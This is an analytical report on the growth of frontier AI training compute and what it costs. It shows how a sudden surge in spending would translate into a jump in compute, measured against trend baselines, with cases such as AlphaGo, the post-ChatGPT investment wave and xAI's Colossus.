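# Spending surges and sudden jumps in frontier AI training compute

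## What a training run costs and why its compute has grown faster than chips have improved

To train an AI model, thousands of computer chips process large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023. The largest training run on public record, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

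A frontier training run is one at or near the largest size anyone has carried out by that date. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out, and finds that the compute used to train such models has grown about 4.2x a year since 2018 (90 per cent confidence interval 3.6x to 4.9x). Chips became only about 1.4x faster each year. Most of the difference came from higher spending, as developers used more chips and ran them for longer on a single model.

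### One run, worked through

Four quantities multiply to give the size of any run:

**training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time**

Speed per chip is the peak rate on the manufacturer's specification sheet, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). FLOP without the "/s" is an amount of computation. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that the chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

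Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024, on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips (Rahman, *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*). The peak speed of one chip can be worked out from xAI's Colossus, a much larger machine. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Colossus had 200,000 chips of the H100 family and a combined peak of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. Meta's chips therefore had a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation, the rate that paper assumes, they delivered 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Epoch AI puts the whole run at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it needed about 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days. That is about 26 million chip-hours, the unit that matters for the cost.

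The sum is simple because all the chips were the same kind. Most companies own a mixture, so analysts convert their chips into H100-equivalents, units of capacity equal to the peak performance of one H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing each chip's peak rate on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The number format matters because chips handle short numbers faster than long ones. The 10¹⁵ FLOP/s above is for 16-bit numbers, and the 8-bit rate is about twice that. Because the conversion compares only the chips' specifications, two fleets with the same total in H100-equivalents can differ a good deal in what they achieve on a real training run.

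### The bill for a run and the price of a cluster

The cost of training GPT-4 can reasonably be measured in two ways. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimates that the hardware cost $800 million to buy and that the run cost $40 million. The first figure is the up-front cost, which is part of a company's capital expenditure (capex), or spending on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The second is the amortised cost, which includes electricity and the value the hardware lost while the run was using it. The rest of the purchase price counts towards whatever the owner uses the chips for next.

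The loss of value comes from progress elsewhere. A chip a year old still does what it did, but a new one offers more for the money. Cottier and colleagues put this loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip with about 72 per cent of its price after twelve months. Over shorter periods the hardware sheds value at a yearly rate of about 32 per cent, so:

**amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-years used × 0.32**

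The Llama run illustrates both costs. An H100 sold for around $30,000 in 2023. Cottier and colleagues multiply a chip's price by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers, which gives a cost of roughly $60,000 per installed H100 and about $990 million for all 16,384. The run used 26 million chip-hours, or about 3,000 chip-years, for which the formula gives a cost of about $59 million. Epoch AI estimates $50 million. A somewhat lower figure is to be expected, because the H100 had been on the market since September 2022 and had already lost part of its value when Meta began the run.

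A third method multiplies chip-hours by the cloud rental price. Cottier and colleagues find that it gives costs about twice as high on average as the amortised method, because large developers own their hardware or rent it at private rates. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and had an amortised cost of $490 million, which suggests a rough rule of thumb of about $2 per H100-hour.

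Confusing hardware cost with amortised cost leads to large errors. Colossus cost about $7 billion in hardware, and Grok 4 cost about $500 million in amortised terms. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about fourteen. That is the number of runs of Grok 4's size the hardware cost would cover, not how many times larger a run the cluster's owner could train. Fourteen such runs would keep 200,000 H100s busy for about two years.

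Both figures also omit some costs. Cottier and colleagues count only the final run, and estimate that experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the full development cost of the four models they examined closely. The figures also exclude the buildings. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion of capex and $0.9 billion a year in operating expenses for a complete one-gigawatt data centre, so nearly all the money is needed before the first model is produced.

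### Where the growth came from

Epoch AI has split the growth of frontier training compute since 2018 into its parts by fitting separate trends to chip speed, number of chips and training time. Because growth in these factors multiplies, Epoch AI calculates each one's share using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. It divides the logarithm of each trend by the sum of the three logarithms. If one factor doubles and another quadruples, for example, the product grows eightfold, and on this measure the first contributes a third of the growth and the second two thirds.

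| Factor | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 0.34 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 0.52 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 0.43 | 33% |

Multiplying the three rates gives growth of 3.65x a year, well below the 4.17x that Epoch AI measures directly on the same class of models. The gap comes from missing data, because developers disclosed the number of chips for some models and the length of the run for others, so each trend covers a slightly different set of models. When Epoch AI uses only models with all three numbers and multiplies them for each model, the product grows 4.27x a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct measurement. Only 22 models have utilisation estimates, and these suggest a rise of 1.1x a year, so utilisation plays a small part at most.

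The shares are less precise than their two digits imply. Epoch AI's 10th to 90th percentile range for annual growth is 1.50x to 1.91x for the number of chips and 1.37x to 1.71x for training time, so it is not certain which of them contributed more. Starting the series in 2017 raises the growth of chip speed to 1.6x a year, which would increase its share to about a third if the other rates stayed the same.

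More chips and longer runs both count as spending, because a run's amortised cost depends on chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. Meta could have used twice as many chips for half as long and paid about the same. Chip-hours per frontier run grew about 2.6x a year (1.69 × 1.53), which accounts for 73 per cent of the growth in the table.

Extra chips need new capital, but a developer can also suddenly raise its spending on a model by training it for longer on the cluster it already has. Keeping the cluster on one model for six months instead of three doubles that model's amortised cost without any purchase, though the developer gives up whatever else the cluster would have done. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, which limits this option.

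### A faster chip and a cheaper FLOP

The remaining 27 per cent, the part due to faster chips, reflects some extra spending as well as technical progress, because faster chips cost more. Nvidia's GB300, which reached buyers in 2025, performs roughly 200 times as well as the P100 of 2016, but Epoch AI puts its price at 5.5 times the P100's after inflation. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much computation. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending per chip accounts for about a third of the gain in speed.

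Price-performance, the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys (in FLOP/s per dollar), leaves this effect out. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by about 1.35x a year over the long run, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25x to 1.47x. Supercomputer data from Pilz and colleagues give a similar figure. The performance of leading systems grew 2.5x a year between 2019 and 2025 and their hardware cost grew 1.9x a year, which implies that performance per dollar grew about 1.3x a year. The number of chips in these systems grew only 1.6x a year, so the cost per chip must have risen by about 1.2x a year.

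Recent progress has been faster and much less steady. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to the end of 2025. Almost all of that gain came after mid-2024, when performance per dollar roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. The chips on sale in a given year are therefore a better guide than the average rate of improvement to how much compute a sudden increase in spending would buy.

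Performance per dollar also depends on who is buying. Google's TPU v6e provides about two and a half times as much peak performance per dollar as the GB300, but only at the price Google pays its manufacturing partners. An outside customer would probably pay a margin on top of that. All these figures leave out running costs. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses purchase prices that exclude electricity, cooling and infrastructure, and measures speed on 32-bit numbers, a format most AI training has since moved away from.

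### Why cost and price-performance do not multiply out

A second way to explain the growth of training compute starts from spending. Cottier and colleagues find that the amortised cost of frontier runs grew 2.4x a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. If each dollar also bought 1.35x as much computation as the year before, compute should have grown by 2.4 × 1.35, or about 3.2x a year. The measured rate is 4.2x, and over five years this gap compounds to a factor of nearly four.

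Part of the gap between compute growth and chip improvement comes from number formats. Cottier and colleagues measure hardware progress by speed on 32-bit numbers, which they say leaves out the one-time gains from shorter formats. Developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training during these years, and partly on to 8-bit, and each move let a given chip do more operations per second. The compute series counts all of those operations.

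The treatment of Google's chips may matter even more. Google designs its own TPUs and did not sell them in this period, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost. Without the models trained on TPUs, cost growth rises from 2.4x to 3.0x a year, and 3.0 × 1.35 is about 4.1x. Chip counts give a similar result, since chip-hours grew 2.6x a year and the cost per chip grew 1.2x, which implies that spending grew about 3.1x. The series without TPUs has only 22 models, so I would not rely heavily on this agreement, but 2.4x looks more likely to be too low than too high.

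Pilz and colleagues find a similar gap, with hardware costs growing 1.9x a year while the amortised cost of a training run grows 2.4x. One reason they give is that training times lengthened by about 1.4x a year, which raises the amortised cost of a run even on an unchanged cluster. This alone is enough to close the gap. Their other reason, the rising cost of research staff, does not apply because the 2.4x series covers only hardware and energy.

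Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 24 times as much training compute as GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 12 times the amortised cost. That is equivalent to annual growth of 3.9x in compute, 3.0x in cost and 1.3x in computation per dollar. The last two rates multiply to give the first because the cost and compute estimates cover the same training runs. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

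If spending grew 2.4x, it accounts for about 61 per cent of the logarithmic growth in compute. If it grew 3.0x, it accounts for 77 per cent, close to the 73 per cent calculated from chip-hours. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending.

### Ten times the budget in one year

If higher spending has driven most of the growth in training compute, a sudden rise in spending might produce a sudden rise in compute. A spending surge is a period when spending on compute rises well above its previous trend. A compute jump is the factor by which a training run then exceeds the size the compute trend predicted for its date. The question is how large a jump money alone could buy, and how many years of ordinary progress it would equal.

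This section's calculation uses the example of a leading developer spending ten times its planned compute budget in one year. Such plans already include steep growth. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Ten times that plan would be $500 billion, some thirty times what OpenAI spent in 2025. OpenAI also rents nearly all of its hardware, so another company would have to buy and install the machines before OpenAI could rent them. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to serving users rather than to research or training.

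Under the simplest assumptions, ten times the money buys a training run ten times larger than planned. This requires that the developer can raise $500 billion, that enough chips are available at close to their old price, and that the largest run gets at least its usual share of them.

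## How to choose the trend against which a jump is measured

A training run ten times larger than the trend predicted for its date is a compute jump of ten. How much that means depends on how fast runs were growing anyway. At about fourfold a year, a developer that did nothing unusual would reach the same size in less than two years. Dividing two logarithms gives the exact figure:

**years of trend = ln(jump) / ln(yearly growth factor)**

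A quantity that multiplies by g every year multiplies by gᵗ in t years, so a jump by a factor of J equals ln J / ln g years of growth. For a tenfold jump and growth of 4x a year, this gives 2.30 / 1.39, or 1.66 years. At 4.5x a year, the middle of the 4x to 5x range that Epoch AI recommends as a baseline, it gives 2.30 / 1.50, or 1.53 years. Doubling the jump to twentyfold adds only six months at 4x a year, so a moderate error in the size of a jump changes the number of years little.

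Comparing a run with the wrong date does more harm. Suppose last year's largest run had a size of 1 and the trend predicted 4 for this year. A run ten times the predicted size would be 40. Compared with last year's run, it would look like a fortyfold jump, worth 2.7 years of trend growth, but one of those years has passed and would have brought fourfold growth anyway. The same mistake is possible with budgets. Ten times OpenAI's 2026 plan would look like a thirtyfold jump if compared with its 2025 spending.

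### Ten years of progress in one step

Measuring jumps in years makes them comparable across very different technologies. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, covers 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The group wanted a base rate for sudden leaps to help judge whether AI is likely to advance that way.

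For each new record in a trend, the researchers calculated the average rate of progress up to the previous record. They worked out how many years of progress at that rate the new record represented, then subtracted the years that had passed since the previous record. In their example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They noted every discontinuity of more than ten years and called those of a hundred years or more large.

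This agrees with the formula above if the trend is exponential and the previous record was on it. The fortyfold rise equals 2.66 years of growth at 4x per year, and subtracting the year that passed leaves 1.66 years.

In its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts says it treated a trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else. When progress sped up, the researchers generally waited for the third point before accepting the faster rate as the new trend. Under this rule, a spending surge that lasts a few years becomes the trend, and later training runs look unremarkable. The baseline therefore has to come from data that end before the surge begins. The researchers called a jump robust if they judged that the earlier data formed a clear enough line for the new point to count as a real departure from it.

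Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and ten events produced robust discontinuities of over a century. AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities, so these counts are closer to an upper bound than to a typical rate. The two AI trends in the set, image recognition and chess ratings, had no discontinuities of ten years or more.

### How the baseline decides the verdict

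By AI Impacts' threshold, a jump in training compute is a discontinuity only if it covers ten years of growth at the trend's rate. The jump must be about a million times the predicted size (4¹⁰) if the trend is 4x growth a year, but only about 29 times (1.4¹⁰) if the trend is chips becoming 1.4x faster each year.

| Baseline | Growth per year | Years in a tenfold jump | Jump that equals ten years |
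|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute, middle of range | 4.5x | 1.5 | 3.4 million |
| Frontier training compute, low end of range | 4x | 1.7 | 1.0 million |
| Cost of frontier runs, higher estimate | 3x | 2.1 | 59,000 |
| Speed per chip | 1.4x | 6.8 | 29 |

In each row, "tenfold" means ten times what that row's trend predicted. In the example, the developer's run of 40 is ten times the 4 that the compute trend predicted, which puts it 1.7 years ahead of that trend. The hardware trend predicted only 1.4, so the same run is 29 times that prediction and almost exactly ten years ahead.

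The argument for using the compute trend is that it describes what would probably have happened without the surge, since developers already plan to increase spending steeply. Past extrapolations of the trend also match actual training runs fairly well. Extending a 4x trend from GPT-3, Epoch AI gets 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the release date of GPT-4, compared with its estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for the actual run. For Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, the trend gives 4 × 10²⁵ and Epoch AI's estimate is 5 × 10²⁵.

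That test makes the trend look somewhat more accurate than it was, because Epoch AI chose the growth rate after seeing those models. Data up to June 2020 would have given growth of 3.2x a year for all notable models (those that are highly cited, state of the art or otherwise significant) and 6.9x for frontier models. Extending these rates from GPT-3 to the date of GPT-4 predicts roughly 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, respectively. GPT-4 was a jump of about 2.6x over the lower prediction but fell short of the higher one by a factor of three.

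The hardware trend shows what a constant budget would buy, so it has the advantage of not assuming that spending rises every year. If spending across the industry stopped growing, it would be the right guide to how long competitors would need to catch up with a developer that had made one enormous purchase. While spending is growing, however, even an ordinary year looks like a large jump against the hardware trend, because a single year of 4x growth puts a run 3.1 years ahead of it. The compute trend is the better baseline for a surge that comes on top of increases already planned.

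### Jumps that came from effort or expense

Most of AI Impacts' large discontinuities involved a new kind of machine or material, such as the telegraph cable or the ballistic missile. The clearest exception is the SS Great Eastern, a mid-nineteenth-century British steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, suggests that the ship existed mainly because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good, and calls it an "unforced investment". This is an interpretation of the ship's history, not a comparison of budgets. The ship never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for four decades.

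The size of the Great Eastern's jump also depends heavily on the trend chosen. AI Impacts had no full record of ship sizes, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships instead. Their size had been growing faster than exponentially, closer to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. The Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve, compared with about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend.

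Germany's Paris Gun of 1918, which fired shells 42 kilometres high, may be a similar case. AI Impacts measures the jump as equal to 227 years of progress at the previous rate. Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time, but nobody had found it worth building until the German army wanted a weapon to frighten Parisians.

The atomic bomb is a mixed case. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives, and it produced a jump in energy released per unit of weight equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. But physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, and no budget could have got that much energy out of chemical explosives. AI Impacts also found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, though it considers the evidence weak.

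A spending surge on compute is more like the ship than the bomb, because the developer buys more of what it already knows how to use. Grace leaves open whether discontinuities come more from insights than from "turning known cranks". But she finds that trends in the size of objects had over five discontinuities each, compared with an average of around two. This may be because a determined buyer can order something bigger, which is also true of a training run.

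### AlphaGo and the step of 2015 and 2016

Some AI training runs may have used far more compute than the existing trend predicted. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) studied 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. They found that a separate group of very large runs appeared in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Large companies trained these models, and the researchers presume that the companies' bigger budgets made the break from the trend possible. Compute for smaller models kept doubling every five to six months.

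The paper gives the size of the step as 10 to 100 times in one place but as two to three orders of magnitude, or 100 to 1,000 times, in another. With compute doubling every 5.7 months, or growing about 4.3x a year, a tenfold step equals 1.6 years of growth at the trend rate, a hundredfold step 3.2 years and a thousandfold step 4.7 years. Even a thousandfold step is less than half of AI Impacts' ten years.

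The apparent step in training compute may not be real. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large models by eye, then looked for a statistical cut-off that reproduced their choice. They also describe another interpretation, in which compute followed a single trend, doubling every four months until the end of 2017 and every five months afterwards. They prefer the step because the single trend predicts later developments less well, and because they attribute the large models to "a drastic departure in funding".

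Epoch AI's later analysis, with three times as many compute estimates, gives the step less support. For notable models as a whole, a trend with a break in it fits no better than plain exponential growth. Among frontier models, however, Epoch AI finds that growth slowed around 2018. It tentatively suggests that earlier experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so developers could scale up quickly until runs of about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters. If so, the years around 2015 are a poor guide to what a surge could do today, when the leading developers already spend tens of billions of dollars a year.

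AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two later versions of the Go program, are a clearer test. AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017. Sevilla and colleagues cite Alex Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, released more than two and a half years later, needed only 1.5 times as much compute. A trend line through GPT-3 that grows 4.2x a year predicts about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP for October 2017. AlphaGo Zero used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 28 times the prediction, which is equal to 2.3 years of growth at that rate. Rough outside estimates put AlphaGo Zero's cost at $35 million and GPT-3's at $4.6 million, so higher spending probably explains much of the jump.

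Epoch AI's growth rate of 4.2x a year excludes these two programs. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3x, because two very high points near the start flatten the fitted trend. A tenfold jump then equals 1.9 years of trend growth instead of 1.6. Including the outliers also makes them harder to detect, because it raises the compute predicted for their own date.

A researcher who leaves out points merely because they are too large will never find a jump. Epoch AI has a better reason for leaving out the two Go programs: unlike typical models of the time, they used most of their training compute to generate their own data by simulating games. A researcher can still test whether they were a jump by fitting the trend without them and measuring how far above it they lie.

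### Purchases and installed chips

Hardware data add another source of error, because an analyst can count either the chips a company buys in a year or all the chips it has. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an overview of its research as of November 2026, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Computing capacity grew 2.6x in a year. These rates are so close that an analyst could easily confuse the two quantities.

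Suppose a company starts the year with a capacity of 1 and plans to buy 1.6 more, for a total of 2.6, but buys 16 instead. If every chip arrives within the year and the company retires none, it ends the year with 17. Its purchases are ten times what it planned, but its installed capacity is about 6.5 times what it planned. Comparing year-end capacity with capacity at the start of the year would wrongly put the jump at 17.

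For training, the relevant figure is installed capacity, because the company can use its old chips alongside the new ones. The growth factor in the formula must measure the same quantity as the jump. Here, installed capacity usually grows 2.6x a year, so a 6.5x jump equals 2.0 years of growth at the usual rate.

### Missing data since early 2025

Setting a baseline for training compute requires knowing how large recent runs were. Outsiders often do not know this for closed models, whose developers keep training details private. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable base models from 2023 and has compute figures for only 44 of them. The first model in its dataset above 10²⁶ FLOP is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. The public record of the largest runs still ends with Grok 4, from July 2025.

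If growth had continued at 4.2x a year, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026. Public data don't show whether growth has slowed or a developer has trained a model that large without disclosing it. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period probably become publicly known, but often some time after training, and a company can release a model without revealing its compute. At 4.2x a year, a six-month delay alone shifts the comparison by a factor of two.

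Epoch AI's fitted trend uses data only up to May 2024. When the trend is extended to late 2026, the two ends of its 90 per cent interval give predictions that differ by a factor of about two. Sevilla and colleagues expect most estimates of individual runs to be accurate only to within a similar factor. Given this uncertainty, a tenfold jump would still stand out if the size of the run became known, but a twofold jump would not.

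## What the investment wave after ChatGPT did to AI compute

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of 2023 companies were spending more than four times as much on Nvidia's AI chips. This is the best-documented spending surge so far, so it gives some idea of how extra spending affects training runs. The surge had a large effect on chip sales, took longer to show up in total capex, and had almost no visible effect on the size of the largest runs.

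### Capex from 2022 to 2026

Most of the money came from hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres. The four biggest spenders, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, spent a combined total of more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a running tally on Fitzgerald's blog Platformonomics (Fitzgerald, 2026). That brought their total for the year so far to over $515 billion. In October they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year: $220 billion at Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion at Meta.

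| Year | Capex of the four companies | Change on the year before | Capex at the 2020–2022 growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% | $159 billion |
| 2023 | $155 billion | −3% | $204 billion |
| 2024 | $251 billion | +62% | $261 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +66% | $334 billion |
| 2026 (guidance) | $720–740 billion | +73% to +78% | $427 billion |

The 2023 and 2024 totals come from *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), by the blog Platformonomics, and the 2025 total comes from its *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The 2022 total comes from *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a series by the American investment company Vanguard, whose figures for 2023 and 2025 are within about a billion dollars of the blog's. Vanguard puts capex at $97 billion in 2020, so capex grew about 28 per cent a year in the two years before the wave. The last column shows what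 capex would have been if it had kept growing at that rate.

On this measure the surge came late. Capex fell slightly in the year after ChatGPT's release and did not overtake its earlier trend until 2025. Guidance for 2026 is about 1.7 times what the trend predicts, or a little over two years of growth at the old rate. However, the trend is based on only two years of data, and Amazon was still spending heavily on its retail business after a pandemic building boom. The underlying growth rate was probably lower than 28 per cent, which would make the surge larger.

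In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, raised its capex by 45 per cent, while Meta and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, cut theirs. Google did not noticeably speed up its spending until more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2024) puts the combined 2023 capex of Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $127 billion, the same as in 2022. Amazon spent $67.5 billion of the 2022 total, more than half, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2023), and its spending included a lot besides computers.

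Amazon's capex includes spending on its retail business. AWS accounted for $96.5 billion of the company's $134.7 billion in 2025, so counting the whole sum as data centre spending overstates it by almost $40 billion. Leaving out finance leases has the opposite effect. These leases let a company install servers now and pay for them over their useful life, and they made up about a quarter of Microsoft's capex in 2025. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* combines cash spending and new finance leases from company filings into a consistent series. Across five companies, including Oracle, capex grew 70 per cent a year from the release of GPT-4 and came to nearly $500 billion in 2025.

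### The surge in chip sales

Chip sales responded much sooner. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), while the big four's total capex was flat.

By Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, Nvidia's sales of AI computing power grew mostly because buyers spent more, and partly because the chips improved. In the last quarter of 2022, Nvidia sold AI chips with the computing power of about 77,000 H100s, for roughly $2.5 billion at the prices Epoch AI assumes. A year later, it sold the equivalent of 450,000 H100s for $11.4 billion. Spending grew 4.6x and the computing power sold grew 5.8x. The remaining factor of about 1.3 came from buyers moving from the older A100 to the H100, which cost about twice as much but had about three times the peak performance.

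The same estimates help explain how Nvidia's AI chip sales could surge while the hyperscalers' capex stayed flat. By these estimates, sales rose from about $10 billion in 2022 to $29 billion in 2023. That increase was only about an eighth of the four hyperscalers' 2023 capex, and other companies bought some of the chips, so the hyperscalers could pay for their share by spending less on other things.

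Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter across all chip makers had grown roughly 6x in 2023 and about 2.5x a year since 2024. The later rate fits the capex figures well. Spending grew 1.7x a year, and Epoch AI measured a 1.49x annual gain in performance per dollar from 2023 to 2025. Multiplying the two gives 2.5x.

If 2023 had been an ordinary year by that standard, capacity additions would have grown 2.5x instead of 6x. The excess is a factor of 2.4, equivalent to ln 2.4 / ln 2.5, or 0.96, years of trend growth. A surge that more than quadrupled spending on Nvidia's AI chips therefore put chip supply about one year ahead of trend. Supply has kept that lead but has grown more slowly since.

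This calculation uses a baseline from after the surge. A baseline should normally end before the surge begins, but the earlier data cover too short a period to provide one. Nvidia's quarterly sales rose only from 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2022 to 77,000 in the fourth, as one chip generation gave way to the next. That is growth of 17 per cent a year, and at that rate the 2023 surge would equal about ten years of progress, which is absurd. Better support for the 2.5x rate comes from the leading AI supercomputers, which improved at the same rate from 2019 to 2025, a period that began well before ChatGPT.

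Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They could also reflect another gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

### Training runs before and after ChatGPT

If the surge in investment had gone directly into larger training runs, the compute used in the largest runs should have grown faster after 2022. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4x to 6x. This single rate covers the whole period, so it cannot show whether growth changed partway through.

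In a rough comparison of record runs, training compute grew slightly more slowly after the investment wave began than before it. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released a little under three years earlier, so the record grew about 4.5x a year. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, too soon for the new investment to have paid for its training. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the record grew about 3.9x a year.

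Growth of 4x a year from GPT-4 would put the largest training run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. If the compute for that run had also risen by the 2.4-fold excess in chip supply, it would have reached 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4 matched the 4x trend, although the margin of error in such estimates could hide a small acceleration.

The only estimates for 2026 are unofficial. *My picture of the present in AI*, a page on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's "Spud" at around 10²⁷ FLOP. It assumes that a developer trains one model for three months on about 300 megawatts of chips, such as 200,000 H100s, at 40 per cent utilisation, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷. Another LessWrong page, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, has the same figure for the largest models of 2026. The 4x trend from GPT-4 reached 1.3 × 10²⁷ in March 2026, so these estimates are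 almost exactly on it. They are weak evidence because they are based on the hardware a developer could have used, not on anything it disclosed about the run.

Developers do not always use that hardware for a bigger training run, and even a developer with ten times the money could choose a smaller run. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after using less compute than it had for the model's predecessor in pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. Each earlier GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern. OpenAI had more chips than ever, but its large GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people earlier that year.

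### Why the largest runs stayed on trend

Rising budgets were already part of the trend in training compute, so developers had to spend two or three times as much on a frontier run each year to keep up with it. Much of the new investment covered these increases.

The trend probably could not have continued without the wave. By early 2025 xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 chips of the H100 family, equal to about three quarters of all the AI computing power Nvidia sold in 2022. In the last quarter of 2024 alone, Nvidia sold 680,000 such chips, more than three times as many as Colossus held. If chip supply had stayed near its 2022 level, the training runs of 2025 would probably have fallen below the trend. A surge can therefore have a large effect without changing the growth rate, by preventing a slowdown.

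Most of the new chips also went to other uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The total is probably still below half if the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta are included. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses a large part of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Even Colossus held only 1 to 3 per cent of the world's AI chip capacity during 2025. Capacity spread this widely can grow sixfold without much effect on the largest training run.

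Delays spread the effect out further. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year. Buildings and power connections can take much longer, and training then takes months. As late as October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

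Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, was released 27 months after ChatGPT. At 4x a year, training compute grows more than 20-fold in that time. A 2.4-fold excess in chip supply is hard to detect against that growth, especially when it arrives gradually.

### xAI and Colossus

The closest real case to a sudden tenfold budget increase is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. It rented computing power from Oracle and had no large cluster of its own until it opened Colossus in 2024. Within a year of that opening, it had carried out the largest training run on public record. The capacities below are Epoch AI's estimates.

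| Date | Event | Capacity or training compute |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Colossus 1 starts up | 25,000 H100-equivalents |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 becomes the largest AI data centre | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 doubles in size | 200,000 H100-equivalents |
| February 2025 | xAI releases Grok 3 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| July 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
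| October 2025 | First part of Colossus 2 is running | 280,000 H100-equivalents |
| April 2026 | Colossus 2 doubles in size | 560,000 H100-equivalents |

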